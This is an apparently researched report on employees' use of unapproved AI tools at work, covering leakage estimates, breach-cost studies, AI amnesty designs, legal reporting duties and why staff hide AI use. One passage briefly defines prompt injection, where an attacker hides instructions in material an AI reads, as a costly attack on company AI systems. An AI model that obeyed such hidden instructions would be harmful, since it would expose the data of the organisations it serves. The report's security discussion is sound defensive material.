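The BlackFog survey mentioned earlier shows that approval can also fail when employees use free versions of approved tools instead of company accounts. Sapio Research questioned 1,000 employees in the UK and 1,000 in the US in November 2025, all at organisations with more than 500 staff, according to BlackFog (2026), which sells software to stop data leaving companies. The 34% who used free versions were a share of all respondents, as SecurityBrief noted, so they numbered about 680.

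Employees may have innocent reasons for using personal accounts on an approved chatbot. A firm may announce that staff can use the chatbot, then buy licences for only a third of them. An employee may already have months of useful chats in the free version and see no reason to start again. The security team may not notice, because the site is on the approved list. Blocking it would also cut off the company version, so the employer needs software that can tell personal accounts from company ones.

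BlackFog also found that 63% of respondents thought it acceptable to use AI tools without IT oversight when the company provided no approved option. This suggests that an approved tool can remove the excuse that people had no alternative, one of the justifications that make a breach easier. But 60% agreed that unsanctioned tools were worth the security risk if they helped people work faster or meet deadlines, and that justification still applies whenever the approved tool is slower. An employer that buys a weak tool because it is cheap may therefore replace very little unsanctioned use.

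#### What happened to 27 shadow IT systems

An employer that finds an unapproved tool can also do things other than replace it. In 2015 and 2016, researchers interviewed 29 people about 27 shadow IT systems at organisations based in Germany and Switzerland and traced what happened to each system after the organisation discovered it.

| Outcome after discovery | Systems |
|---|---|
| Replaced by another system | 11 |
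| Phased out without a replacement | 4 |
| Kept, with the IT department in charge | 4 |
| Kept, with the original business unit in charge | 8 |

Organisations kept 12 of the 27 systems. The ones they dropped generally had both technical faults and problems with people or suppliers. For example, one recycling firm's truck navigation system ran on outdated software, and the company developing it went bankrupt. Organisations usually kept systems that worked well and mattered to the business, and in most of those cases they left the business unit that had created the system in charge.

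A popular chatbot resembles the systems that organisations kept, in that it works, people depend on it and its supplier has not collapsed. Keeping it would mean buying the company version of the chatbot staff already use, so they wouldn't have to learn anything new. An organisation that chooses a different product should expect some unsanctioned use to return. In one of the 27 cases, the organisation managed to replace a large customer database partly because employees created more shadow IT, building extra spreadsheets to make up for what the new system lacked.

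The comparison has limits. The interviewers asked for cases that people found critical or revealing, so the 12 out of 27 is not an estimate of how often employers keep such systems. In addition, most of the systems were business software that a team had built or commissioned, and an organisation can take over a database more easily than hundreds of personal accounts.

### How leakage can fall while sensitive prompts rise

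In the earlier example, a firm has 1,000 staff, of whom 400 use unapproved AI tools and send 5 sensitive prompts a month each. Suppose the firm now supplies an approved tool, and 300 of the 400 switch to it completely while the other 100 carry on as before. Another 200 employees, who had not used AI at work, start using the approved tool and send sensitive prompts at the same rate.

| | Before | After |
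|---|---|---|
| People using AI | 400 | 600 |
| People using unapproved tools | 400 | 100 |
| Sensitive prompts a month outside any contract | 2,000 | 500 |
| Sensitive prompts a month under contract | 0 | 2,500 |
| All sensitive prompts a month | 2,000 | 3,000 |

Data leakage has fallen by three quarters, yet the firm's staff now send half as much sensitive material again to AI services. Whether the firm is safer overall depends on how risky a prompt is under contract. If r is the expected harm from a prompt under contract as a fraction of the harm from one outside it, the approved tool reduces total harm when

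500 + 2,500 × r < 2,000

which is true when r is below 0.6. For an ordinary supplier agreement, the company account's controls over retention, access and training probably put r well below that. For a document that must not go to any outside company at all, r is close to 1, and the firm has increased the expected harm by half. A firm with many documents of the second kind should keep them out of the approved tool as well.

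Netskope recorded a broadly similar pattern. While the share of AI users on company accounts more than doubled, detected data policy violations involving AI doubled to an average of 223 a month per organisation. Prompts rose sixfold, so violations per prompt fell by about two thirds. Neither number measures data leakage directly, because a violation can happen in an approved tool. Netskope also reports that half of organisations have no enforceable data protection policy for AI applications, so sensitive prompts there may go undetected. It infers that the true increase was larger, which is plausible, but Netskope has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it would help sell its software.

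The switching rate in the example may be too high. After the change, 100 of the 600 AI users (17%) still use unapproved tools, whereas 47% of AI users in Netskope's data were still on personal accounts. If 47% of the firm's 600 users kept sending all their sensitive prompts through personal accounts, leakage would be 1,410 prompts a month, a fall of 30% rather than 75%. If the number of users also doubled to 800, leakage would be 1,880 prompts a month, barely lower than before the change.

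Even then the tool might be working well. Some of those 400 new users would have started using AI anyway, as employees everywhere were doing. If all of them had, and the firm had supplied no tool, 800 people would be sending 4,000 sensitive prompts a month to unapproved tools. Compared with that, the approved tool would have more than halved leakage, even though leakage would have barely fallen since the purchase. A fair test would compare organisations that supply a tool with similar ones that do not, over the same months.

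### What breach costs can show

Leaking a supplier's prices may cost a firm nothing or lose it a major contract, and counting prompts does not distinguish the two. IBM's yearly study of data breaches estimates the cost of shadow AI. The Ponemon Institute does the research, and IBM, which sells security products, sponsors and publishes it.

The extra $670,000 per breach mentioned earlier comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, which covered 600 breached organisations. Breaches cost an average of $4.74 million at organisations with a high level of shadow AI and $4.07 million at those with little or none. The 20% of organisations that had a security incident involving shadow AI reported an average cost of $4.63 million, about $200,000 above the average for all breaches. This smaller difference is more relevant to an employer estimating the cost of leakage through unapproved tools,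 because it is based on breaches that involved shadow AI rather than on how much shadow AI an organisation had.

The 2026 edition covered 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that the share reporting incidents involving shadow AI had risen to 43%, and that those breaches cost an average of $5.39 million. That was $400,000 above the overall average of $4.99 million. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) adds that more than one in five of the organisations affected paid a regulatory fine. Ponemon recruits a different sample each year, so the rise from 20% to 43% does not mean that particular companies got worse. Security teams may also have become better at noticing AI when they investigate a breach.

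An employer can't read any of these gaps as the money it would save by supplying a tool. Its expected yearly loss from breaches is

expected loss = q × C

where q is the chance of a breach in a year and C is its cost. Every organisation in the study had already had a breach, so the study contains no information about q. Suppose a firm has a 4% chance of a breach each year, and suppose that eliminating shadow AI really would make a breach $670,000 cheaper. The saving is then 4% of $670,000, or $26,800 a year, which might not cover the licences. If the approved tool also makes a breach less likely, the saving is larger, but IBM's data cannot show by how much.

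The 2025 study also somewhat supports the earlier suspicion that poor security explains part of the $670,000. Organisations with a severe shortage of security skills had average breach costs of $5.22 million, against $3.65 million for the rest. A firm short of security staff probably also has more unsanctioned AI, because nobody has time to look for it or to assess an alternative. A chatbot licence would not fix the understaffing. IBM examined each factor in isolation, and it acknowledges that unmeasured differences between organisations might explain some results.

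Buyers of approved tools should also be cautious, because in the same analysis IBM associated shadow AI with about $200,000 of extra cost per breach and the adoption of AI tools in general with about $194,000. Neither number is probably a clean measure of cause and effect. If the first were the saving from eliminating shadow AI, the second would be the cost of adopting AI at all, and the two would nearly cancel out.

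The study's 2025 edition included only breaches of 2,960 to 113,620 records, so it also leaves out the most ordinary kind of leakage, such as a single supplier agreement put into a personal chatbot account.

### What an approved tool leaves unsolved

Approving a tool doesn't make it more accurate. ChatGPT's listing in Slack's directory carries a warning that responses may be inaccurate, which applies equally to business customers. If the chatbot misreads a termination clause in a supplier agreement, the manager gets the wrong date whether she uses a personal or a company account. She may check the company version less carefully, assuming someone in IT has tested it. The one advantage of the company account is that an employer with records can trace the error afterwards.

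An approved tool can also expose confidential information inside the organisation. Employers often connect it to shared drives and databases to answer questions about the business. Suppose the personnel department saved a salary spreadsheet in a folder that everyone could open, and nobody noticed. An employee who asks the connected chatbot what managers earn may get an answer. The data has not leaked in the sense used here, because it stays under the employer's contract, but that is unlikely to reassure the people whose salaries are in the file. Employers can prevent this by correcting the permissions before connecting the tool, though this is slow work in a firm with twenty years of shared folders.

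Outside attackers also target approved systems. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that about one in five organisations in the 2026 breach study had an attack on their own AI models or applications, and that 92% of those lacked proper controls on who could use them. Only 40% of all the organisations applied such controls to their AI models and data. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI will read, was among the most expensive kinds of attack, at an average of $5.89 million. Such instructions can expose more data through a tool with access to the whole company's files than through a personal chatbot that holds one contract.

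Unsanctioned use can happen inside an approved tool. One manager in the Australian interviews described employees using "approved technology with data they have approved access to" in ways that nobody had assessed. Others complained that suppliers switched on new AI features in software the organisation already owned. A product approved in January may therefore be rather different by June, so the employer has to review the approval as the product changes.

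Finally, switching to an approved tool doesn't remove the sensitive prompts people have already sent elsewhere. If the 400 users in the example had sent them at the same rate for a year before the approved tool arrived, they would have put 24,000 into unapproved services. Any prompts still in personal accounts stay there until the account holders delete them. The employer can't delete them, and it doesn't know whom to ask, because people can switch to the approved tool without mentioning the old one.

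## What an AI amnesty promises and what an employer cannot forgive

An employer that declares an amnesty hopes to find out whom to ask about data already sent to AI tools. Employees need to know exactly what it promises in return. If the contracts manager's firm announced an amnesty on 1 March, the terms might look like this.

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Breaches covered | Using an unapproved AI tool or a personal account for work, and entering company information into it |
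| Committed up to | 1 March, the day of the announcement |
| Disclosed to | Two named people in the compliance team |
| Deadline for disclosure | 31 March |
| What each side gives | The employee describes the use and helps to remove the data, and the firm takes no disciplinary action over it |
| Afterwards | The firm supplies an approved tool and punishes later breaches as usual |

Under the 1 March cut-off, the promise covers a supplier agreement that the manager pasted into her chatbot in January and reports on 10 March, but not another that she pastes in on 15 March, even though the disclosure period is still open. Without the cut-off, she could keep pasting in agreements all month and report them all on the last day. Proposals for AI amnesties usually set a period for disclosure but no cut-off date for the breaches themselves.

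An employer that offers an amnesty gives up the penalties in its own rules. The University of Essex's *Use of AI tools to support business processes*, for example, provides for loss of access to AI tools and disciplinary action, either of which a university could waive. In practice, the employer may be giving up very little. ITPro's *Nearly half of UK councils are letting staff use AI tools* found only one council that had acted against an employee for breaching its AI policy. Staff who don't know this may still value the promise.

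A promise not to discipline employees also doesn't rule out other consequences. Employers often ask on disclosure forms how many hours a week AI saves. An employee who answers "ten" may reasonably wonder whether her employer will give her more work or cut her job, and it could do either without disciplining her.

### Measures that resemble an amnesty

People use the word "amnesty" for several measures that lack some of these terms.

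| Measure | Forgives a named person's past breach | Closing date | Unapproved tools stay forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anonymous survey | No, because nobody gives a name | Yes | Yes |
| Standing no-blame channel | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leniency in one case | Yes, if the employer so decides | No | Yes |
| Approving the tool | No | No | No, for that tool |

An anonymous survey is the measure most likely to be mistaken for an amnesty. *AI Amnesty Program*, a four-week consulting service for organisations with 500 to 5,000 staff, consists of an anonymous company-wide survey, focus groups and interviews. In *Why Leaders need an ‘AI Amnesty’ in the workplace*, Salvin sums up his January 2026 proposal as "pause, pardon, and regroup", but he also suggests anonymous portals, whose users would need no pardon because the employer couldn't identify them. An employer can learn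 from an anonymous survey that forty people have put client contracts into chatbots, but not which contracts, so it can't have them deleted or warn the clients.

Hodge (2025), in *Mitigating the risks of ‘shadow AI’*, quotes two lawyers who favour a standing channel for reporting AI use, with no closing date. Sharon Klein wants employees and contractors to report the AI they use so that the organisation can decide whether to allow it, and Martin Schirmbacher wants an internal AI board to be notified early. The Australian Government similarly advises employers to make people feel safe about disclosing AI use, but does not propose a pardon or a deadline.

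Instead of offering amnesty, some employers require employees to disclose AI use and threaten to punish those who don't. Loeb & Loeb's *Key Takeaways from Loeb's AI Summit in Chicago* describes a July 2026 roundtable where in-house lawyers discussed such rules. Many of their companies required employees to disclose AI use in their work product. The lawyers assumed, without a count, that many employees ignored the rule even where they could lose their jobs for it.

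An employer that is lenient about a single breach already knows of it, so the leniency cannot have prompted that disclosure. It may, however, encourage other employees who hear about it to come forward.

Approving a tool permits its future use but does not excuse past use. *The shadow AI economy isn't rebellion, it's an $8.1 billion signal* (Reese, 2025) describes an unnamed insurer where Reese's firm, which sells AI detection, found 27 unauthorised tools in four days. One was a sales workflow that used customers' ZIP codes in a way that broke state insurance rules. The insurer rebuilt it with compliant data and adopted it across the company. Reese mentions no pardon for the sales team, and the new version could not make the earlier sales lawful.

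An employer can also pay staff to be open about their AI use without offering an amnesty. The law firm Shoosmiths did this with a £1 million bonus linked to AI prompts, which staff had to report, according to The Irish Times (2025). Researchers at the business school HEC admired the scheme as an incentive to disclose. Shoosmiths said it created the bonus because it considered AI fundamental to its competitiveness.

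### The amnesties on offer

In *Why Smart Companies Are Granting AI Immunity to Their Employees*, Almassian (March 2025) wrote that the smartest companies were already launching AI amnesties, but named none of them. Since then, consultants and compliance writers have turned the idea into timetables, most of them about 30 days long. O'Connor, founder of the consultancy EPC Group, calls his version an "Amnesty Audit". Other versions appear in Compliance Podcast Network's *The 30-Day Shadow-AI Amnesty*, a TechTarget guide, the work of the consultant Sneider (2026), *The Shadow AI Audit*, and another consultant's set of templates, the *Shadow AI Governance Toolkit*.

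| Proposal | Time to disclose | What staff disclose | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Connor | 30 days | Tools, data, prompts and outputs of any AI workflow they have built | No discipline, and credit for the work |
| Compliance Podcast Network | 30 days | Tool, owner, data, decisions it may influence, existing controls | Safe harbour, but not for reckless or prohibited conduct |
| TechTarget | One to two months | Tool, purpose, type of data, benefits | No punishment |
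| Sneider | 30 days | Tools, frequency, type of data, type of account, time saved | No consequences, in an anonymous survey |
| *Shadow AI Governance Toolkit* | Two weeks | Tools, tasks, type of data, type of account, time saved | No penalty |

O'Connor wants the chief executive or chief financial officer to announce the amnesty, because staff will notice who signed it. He would then have the company rebuild the most useful workflows on its own systems, keep the employees who invented them in charge, and publicly retire the old policy. TechTarget recommends that a committee from legal, personnel, IT and risk management examine the answers and tell staff what it decides.

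The exceptions need more care than most of the proposals give them. Compliance Podcast Network would keep consequences for "reckless or prohibited conduct", but in a firm that bans unapproved AI, all unapproved use is prohibited, so an employee cannot tell whether the amnesty covers her. O'Connor gives better advice. He tells employers to work with a lawyer and to limit the immunity to breaches of policy, excluding separate violations of the law. Archos Labs' *Shadow AI Is Already Here* recommends the opposite, a 30-day amnesty with "No legal disclaimers". That would be friendlier to read, but it could lead staff to believe the employer had forgiven things it has no power to forgive.

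#### The numbers behind the proposals

None of these proposals names an employer that has run an AI amnesty, and none includes a before-and-after comparison with a published method. Three figures circulate instead. Sneider writes that organisations running amnesties achieve voluntary disclosure rates of 60% to 70%. In his notes on sources, he traces the range to another consultant's targets and explains that it comes from "analogous amnesty programs, not AI-specific measured outcomes". Calculating a true disclosure rate would also require knowing how many people had something to disclose, which the employer is trying to find out.

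The *Shadow AI Governance Toolkit* reports that one unnamed client got a 94% response rate to its disclosure form. That figure counts everyone who responded, including any employee who used a chatbot every day and wrote "none".

The closest thing to a result comes from the same consultant, whose *Shadow AI* reports an average 84% reduction in shadow AI at 12 companies in six months. The consultant doesn't name the companies or explain how the reduction was measured. The programme also combined the amnesty with approved tools, training and monitoring, so the tools alone could account for the drop. *Shadow AI* also attributes figures from IBM's 2025 breach report to the 2026 edition, which is another reason for caution.

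O'Connor, Sneider, the toolkit's author and the firm behind *AI Amnesty Program* all offer consulting on the subject. Their commercial interest doesn't make their designs bad, and people who run such programmes may well know which wording works. But consultants have much more reason to mention a client's successful amnesty than a failed one.

### What the law takes out of the employer's hands

An employer can give up only its own rights, not those of clients, patients, regulators or colleagues. Some of its duties to them begin when it learns of a breach.

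Under Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that controls personal data must report a breach to the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It need only record a breach that is unlikely to put anyone's rights or freedoms at risk. If the risk to the people concerned is high, Article 34 generally requires it to tell them too. Unauthorised disclosure counts as a breach, so an employee who pastes personal data into a personal chatbot account may well have caused one. StrukturaFlow, a vendor that writes for Austrian companies, gives customer revenues and salary data as examples. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority said it had received reports of breaches of this kind.

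A disclosure during an amnesty can therefore start the 72-hour notification period. European regulators consider an organisation aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that one has occurred, and they allow it a short investigation first. The organisation would probably need that investigation if an employee wrote only "client files, several times" on the form, but would have little left to investigate if the employee named the client, the file and the date.

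This is a problem for amnesties that collect disclosures first and read them later. TechTarget's committee analyses the disclosures only after the amnesty ends, although it should then act immediately on the high-risk ones. If an employee reports a leaked customer list on day 3 of a 30-day amnesty and the committee first looks at it on day 31, the employer has had the report for 28 days and could hardly argue that it was still investigating. Someone with the authority to call in a lawyer has to read the disclosures every working day.

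Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, warns that unauthorised AI use could lead to fines of tens of millions of euros under the GDPR or the EU AI Act. The GDPR's maximum fine for failing to report a breach is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Most fines are far below the maximum, but an employer that asks its staff about breaches and then does not act on the answers has documented its own failure.

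Compliance Podcast Network argues that the records from an amnesty can also help a company. When US prosecutors assess a compliance programme, they look at whether the company identified its risks, encouraged internal reporting and acted on what it learned. An amnesty produces evidence of the first two, but evidence of the third depends on what the company does with the disclosures. A company that listed a dangerous use in March and left it running until December would have been better off in front of a prosecutor if it had not listed that use.

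Other consequences follow from the work the employee made with AI. The lawyers at Loeb & Loeb's roundtable worried that copyright registrations could be invalidated because the company had not told the copyright office about the AI use. A company that forgives the designer who used the tool still has to correct the registration.

#### Works councils and monitoring

An amnesty usually comes with monitoring. Sneider suggests tracing network traffic to AI services back to individual machines, and the *Shadow AI Governance Toolkit* has IT staff search network logs while colleagues are filling in the no-penalty form, on the grounds that "Employees won't report everything". Suppose the contracts manager plans to report her chatbot on 20 March, but the logs reveal it on the 10th. The terms should specify in advance whether she can still report it under the amnesty.

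In Germany, an employer may need the agreement of its elected works council before starting an amnesty. Under the Works Constitution Act, the council has a right of co-determination over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and it must consent to staff questionnaires that collect personal details. A log search or a named disclosure form could fall under these rules. In 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, partly because the employer could not see what they did there. Company accounts with searchable records are safer, but they are more likely to need the council's agreement and so may take longer to introduce.

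British employers rarely have a works council to negotiate with, but data protection law requires them to have a lawful basis for monitoring and to tell staff about it, with narrow exceptions. TechTarget's advice to record who uses which tool, rather than every prompt, would make both requirements easier to meet.

The EU AI Act originally said that organisations that use AI must work towards adequate AI literacy among their staff. The EU changed that duty in July 2026, so employers should check older summaries, such as TechTarget's, against the current text.

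### Three hard cases

#### A nurse who pasted patient notes

Suppose a nurse pastes a patient's notes into a free chatbot to draft a referral letter. The letter takes ninety seconds, and the only record of the disclosure is in her browser history. Unless she tells the hospital, it will probably never know. Cognetryx, a vendor, describes a similar case of a staff member pasting in a clinical summary to justify a treatment to an insurer.

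A hospital in the EU can forgive her breach of its AI policy, but it must still assess the disclosure under Article 33 of the GDPR. If the notes identify the patient, the hospital will probably have to notify the data protection authority, because health data is among the most sensitive kinds. It may have to tell the patient as well.

The US health privacy law HIPAA requires hospitals to "have and apply appropriate sanctions" against staff who break their privacy rules, so promising those staff no sanction at all would conflict with the law. But hospitals are largely free to choose the sanction, so a hospital could promise that anyone who reports a breach by the deadline will face nothing worse than retraining.

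Unless an assessment finds a low probability that the data was compromised, the hospital must notify the patient without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. It must also report the breach to the federal health department, but can wait until after the end of the year if fewer than 500 people are affected. A colleague's knowledge of the breach counts as discovery, though the nurse's own does not, so if she tells the nurse at the next desk before she tells the compliance office, the 60 days start then. Even if the hospital never asks, the 60 days start on the day when reasonable diligence would have revealed the breach.

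A hospital's promise of amnesty does not bind the body that licenses nurses, which can still open its own case. To be honest with nurses, the hospital would have to tell them this in its announcement, before they fill in the form.

#### A developer who pasted a client's source code

Suppose a developer at a software firm pastes a client's code into his personal chatbot account, and the firm's contract with the client forbids it to share the code. His employer can waive discipline and promise not to pursue him for the cost of the breach. It can't waive the client's right to claim damages or end the contract, and if he signed a confidentiality agreement directly with the client, it can't release him from that.

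The contract determines what the firm must report. Lawyers and security specialists in Hodge's article recommend that companies require suppliers to notify them quickly of any incident, so the firm may have a deadline of a day or two. Without such a clause, the firm may have no express duty to tell the client. Keeping quiet would still be risky, because the client might need to change passwords. O'Connor recommends that the employer replace any exposed credentials after an amnesty, but in this case only the client may be able to do that.

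Source code alone does not normally trigger Article 33 of the GDPR. But developers sometimes test with real customer records, and if the 300 lines include some, the firm has probably leaked personal data that it handles for the client. It must then tell the client without undue delay, and the client decides whether to notify the authority.

Once the developer comes forward under the amnesty, the firm may have to report a breach to the client and might lose the account. Until then, it could truthfully say that it knew of none. A firm should not invite the developer to come forward if it would resent him for putting it in this position.

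#### A manager who used AI to rank staff

Suppose a manager has to cut two jobs from a team of twelve. She pastes everyone's appraisals into a chatbot, asks for a ranking and dismisses the bottom two. The employer can forgive her for using the tool, but it can't forgive the decision on behalf of the two people she dismissed.

Proskauer, a law firm, warns that using general-purpose chatbots to manage people can unintentionally disadvantage one group more than another (a "disparate impact"), exposing employers to claims under US laws against discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. If the two people dismissed are the oldest in the team, they can complain to the federal employment regulator whatever the amnesty promised the manager. Proskauer was commenting on a survey in which most respondents said their company encouraged them to use AI in managing their staff. At such a company, the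 manager may have broken no rule and so need no amnesty, but the employer would still face the same legal risk.

US federal law has no general duty to report such a ranking to a regulator. In the EU, the appraisals are personal data, so the employer has to make the same Article 33 assessment as the hospital. Employees can also request the data the employer holds on them, which may include the ranking. The GDPR also restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The manager will probably reply that she made the decision herself, but whether that is true depends on how closely she followed the list.

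The employer should first review the two dismissals, while it can still reverse them. It should also copy the manager's chat before she deletes it, because the chat may be the only evidence of how she chose whom to dismiss, and US employers must keep personnel records relevant to a dismissal for at least a year. In the other two cases, prompt deletion mostly helps, once the employer has noted what was in the account.

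## Why employees come forward or stay silent

The nurse, the developer and the manager each had to decide whether to tell their employer about AI use it might never have discovered. An amnesty removes the punishment for those who do. Whether that is enough to persuade an employee to come forward depends on what else she would lose by speaking up and how likely her employer is to find out if she stays silent.

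### A lower penalty for people who report

Economists have studied this decision mainly for environmental and safety rules, where the owner of a factory may know about a spill long before an inspector does. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the standard model of deterrence. In such a scheme, people who report a breach pay about as much as they could have expected to pay by keeping quiet. Someone who stays silent expects a penalty of p × S, the chance of detection times the cost of the sanction. A person who reports therefore pays a certain penalty R, set slightly lower:

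R = p × S, less a small discount

Suppose the invented firm, where 400 of the 1,000 staff use unapproved AI tools, checks 50 randomly chosen people a year, and every check reveals whether that person has broken the rule. Each rule-breaker then has a 5% chance of being caught. If an employee who is caught loses 100 points, the expected penalty for staying silent is 5 points. The firm sets the penalty for reporting at 4.9 points, so rule-breakers do slightly better by coming forward. The expected penalty for breaking the rule falls only from 5 points to 4.9, so almost everyone it deterred before will still obey the rule.

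If all 400 users report themselves, the firm needs only 30 checks instead of 50 to keep the same 5% chance of checking anyone who stays silent, because only 600 staff remain. Kaplow and Shavell also count reduced risk as a benefit, because a cautious employee would rather lose 4.9 points for certain than face a 5% chance of losing 100.

Offices often don't meet the conditions for this result. Employees must know that they have broken a rule, and many AI users in the Melbourne survey were unsure what was allowed. The employer must keep checking the people who don't report, because if p falls to zero, nobody will volunteer for any penalty. It also needs penalties it can adjust in small steps, which is easier with fines than with warnings and dismissals. Finally, reporting must not harm the employee beyond the penalty itself, and an AI amnesty is least likely to meet this condition.

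A full pardon sets R at zero. An employee who values an unapproved tool at 2 points would not use it if the expected penalty were 5, but she would if she were sure of a pardon. A standing promise of full forgiveness therefore weakens deterrence in a way that a reduced penalty does not. An unexpected, one-off amnesty avoids this because it covers only past breaches, though staff may then expect another. The hospital that promised its nurses nothing worse than retraining was closer to Kaplow and Shavell's scheme than to a pardon.

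### Why a pardon may bring no disclosures

Suppose an unapproved chatbot is worth 8 points a year to an employee, mostly in time saved. The sanction for using it is 100 points and the chance of detection has been 5% a year, so her expected net gain has been 8 − 5 = 3 points a year. The firm then installs monitoring that raises the chance of detection to 10%, and announces an amnesty the same day.

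If she carries on, her expected result is 8 − 10 = −2 points. If she stops, the firm has no new use to detect, but it could still learn of her past use from an old log or a colleague. Suppose the chance of that is 1%, giving an expected loss of 1 point. If she discloses, the amnesty protects her from the sanction, but she loses 4 points in reputation with her manager and colleagues. The firm may also supply an approved tool that gives her 70% of the benefit of the old one, or 5.6 points.

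| Her choice during the amnesty | No approved tool | Approved tool supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on with the unapproved tool | 8 − 10 = −2 | 8 − 10 = −2 |
| Stop or switch without telling anyone | 0 − 1 = −1 | 5.6 − 1 = 4.6 |
| Disclose | 0 − 4 = −4 | 5.6 − 4 = 1.6 |

The employee stops using the unsanctioned tool, switching to an approved one if it exists, and says nothing in either case. The amnesty removes the sanction of 100 that she would otherwise have faced for disclosing, but disclosure still leaves her 3 points worse off than silence in both columns.

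She comes forward only if

c < q × S

where c is what disclosure costs her and q is the chance that the firm discovers her past use after she has stopped. With these figures, q would have to rise from 1% to more than 4%, or c would have to fall from 4 points to less than 1. The quality of the approved tool makes no difference, because she gets it whether or not she discloses.

With the same figures, the highest penalty she would accept for reporting is q × S − c, or 1 − 4 = −3, which means she would need a reward of at least 3 to report. Even a full pardon may therefore be too little when disclosure itself leaves the employee worse off, although it seems too generous by Kaplow and Shavell's logic.

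An employer can therefore reduce hidden use by offering an approved tool, without forgiving anyone. Even if the chance of detection had stayed at 5%, this employee would have switched to the approved tool, because 4.6 points is better than the 3 she was getting. At that detection rate, she would switch to any approved tool that provided more than half the benefit of the unapproved one.

Through an amnesty, the organisation can also learn about the contracts still in an employee's old account and any useful methods she has found. For example, she may have worked out how to check supplier invoices in ten minutes, and the rest of her team could copy her method.

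Employees differ, so an amnesty will usually bring in some disclosures. These tend to come from people with little to lose, such as someone who used a chatbot to tidy up emails, and from people who expect to be found out anyway. The firm most needs to hear from employees who have leaked something serious and are unlikely to be caught, but they have the least reason to come forward.

### What it costs to admit using AI

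The 4 points of lost reputation are invented, but several experiments have tested whether people think less of colleagues who use AI. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants in total. They found that AI users both expect and receive worse ratings for competence and motivation.

In one study described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025), 497 people imagined doing a work task with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to reveal which tool they had used. In another study, 1,215 people rated fictional employees who had received help from AI, help from a person or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent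 and less diligent than both other groups.

The penalty depends on who is judging and on the task. Reif and colleagues asked 1,718 people to act as hiring managers and choose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did. The managers' own pay depended on how well their chosen candidate performed. Those who didn't use AI tended to favour candidates who didn't either, while frequent users leaned towards the daily users. In the last experiment, with 1,006 people, the penalty disappeared when the task was digital and clearly suited to AI. An employee may therefore risk little by admitting that she drafts with a chatbot if everyone else in her office does too. The raters were strangers who had read a short description, and Reif thinks the effect could be weaker between people who know each other's work.

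*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments in which people who disclosed using AI were consistently trusted less than people who did not disclose it. Disclosure reduced students' trust in a professor who used AI for grading by 16%, and clients' trust in a graphic designer by 20% (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and even when the person explained that a human had reviewed the output.

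Trust fell further still when somebody else exposed the AI use. That gives employees a reason to come forward, but usually a weak one. If exposure lowers an employee's reputation by 6 points and disclosure lowers it by 4, disclosing protects it only when the chance of exposure is above two in three, and in the worked example that chance was 1%.

Some employees may also have more to lose than others. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), reviewers assessed identical code and rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average when they believed the engineer had used AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. Reif and colleagues, however, found that the penalty varied little with the age, gender or occupation of the employee they described. If Acar and colleagues are right about their engineers, women and older workers at a software firm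 would risk more than their colleagues by coming forward under an amnesty that offers everyone the same terms.

#### An experiment with real jobs at stake

These experiments mostly asked people to judge someone they had only read about. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, instead hired 450 freelancers on the online labour market Upwork to categorise images. The workers gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer to match it. An HR specialist would review their results and help decide which 30% to invite back at double the pay. Almog told some workers that the specialist would see only their accuracy, and told the others that the specialist would also see how often they changed an answer after seeing the AI's recommendation.

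Workers switched to the AI's recommendation in 30.5% of cases when their reliance on it was private, and in 26.2% when the specialist evaluating them could see it. This visibility lowered their accuracy from 79.1% to 76.4%. The workers sacrificed accuracy to look less dependent on AI, even though they knew the specialist had instructions to judge them only on how accurate they would be in another round of the same task.

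The employer in this experiment supplied the AI and paid people to work with it, so workers had broken no rule and needed no amnesty. They still cared about how their reliance on the AI looked. Workers in a third group also learned that the specialist knew about their strong record on the platform, but even with this reassurance they held back from using the AI.

Almog then examined what the workers feared. Workers could choose which of their qualities the employer would praise in public feedback on their profile. When the feedback would also reveal whether their AI use was above or below average, the share who chose confidence in their own judgment more than doubled. Their fear had some basis, because when workers returned to rate one another for a second job, they penalised adopting three extra AI recommendations slightly more than giving one wrong answer.

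The effect was modest. Workers who knew their AI use was visible still accepted about 86% as many recommendations as the others. The study also measured use of AI, not willingness to admit it. But it is good evidence that being seen to use AI can still deter workers when the tool is approved and they have done nothing wrong.

The social penalty for disclosing AI use may be falling. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that as AI becomes standard practice, observers can infer less about a person from their use of it. Most of the experiments above date from 2025 or earlier, and the number of people who use AI at work has grown since. If the trend continues, an employer might get more disclosures by supplying the tool first and asking about past use a few months later, when using AI no longer seems remarkable. During those months, though, people forget what they pasted, and the documents stay in their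 accounts.

### Other reasons for silence

An employee may stay silent to protect her free time. If disclosing brings her enough extra work to halve the benefit of the approved tool, the tool is worth 2.8 points to her instead of 5.6, and disclosing yields 2.8 − 4 = −1.2. Switching silently would yield 4.6. The firm could promise never to raise targets or cut jobs in response to disclosures, but that promise would be hard to keep when it sets its next budget. The people in Reif and colleagues' experiment who expected to look easier to replace had a similar worry, and perhaps the workers in Ivanti's survey who kept quiet to preserve an advantage over their colleagues did too.

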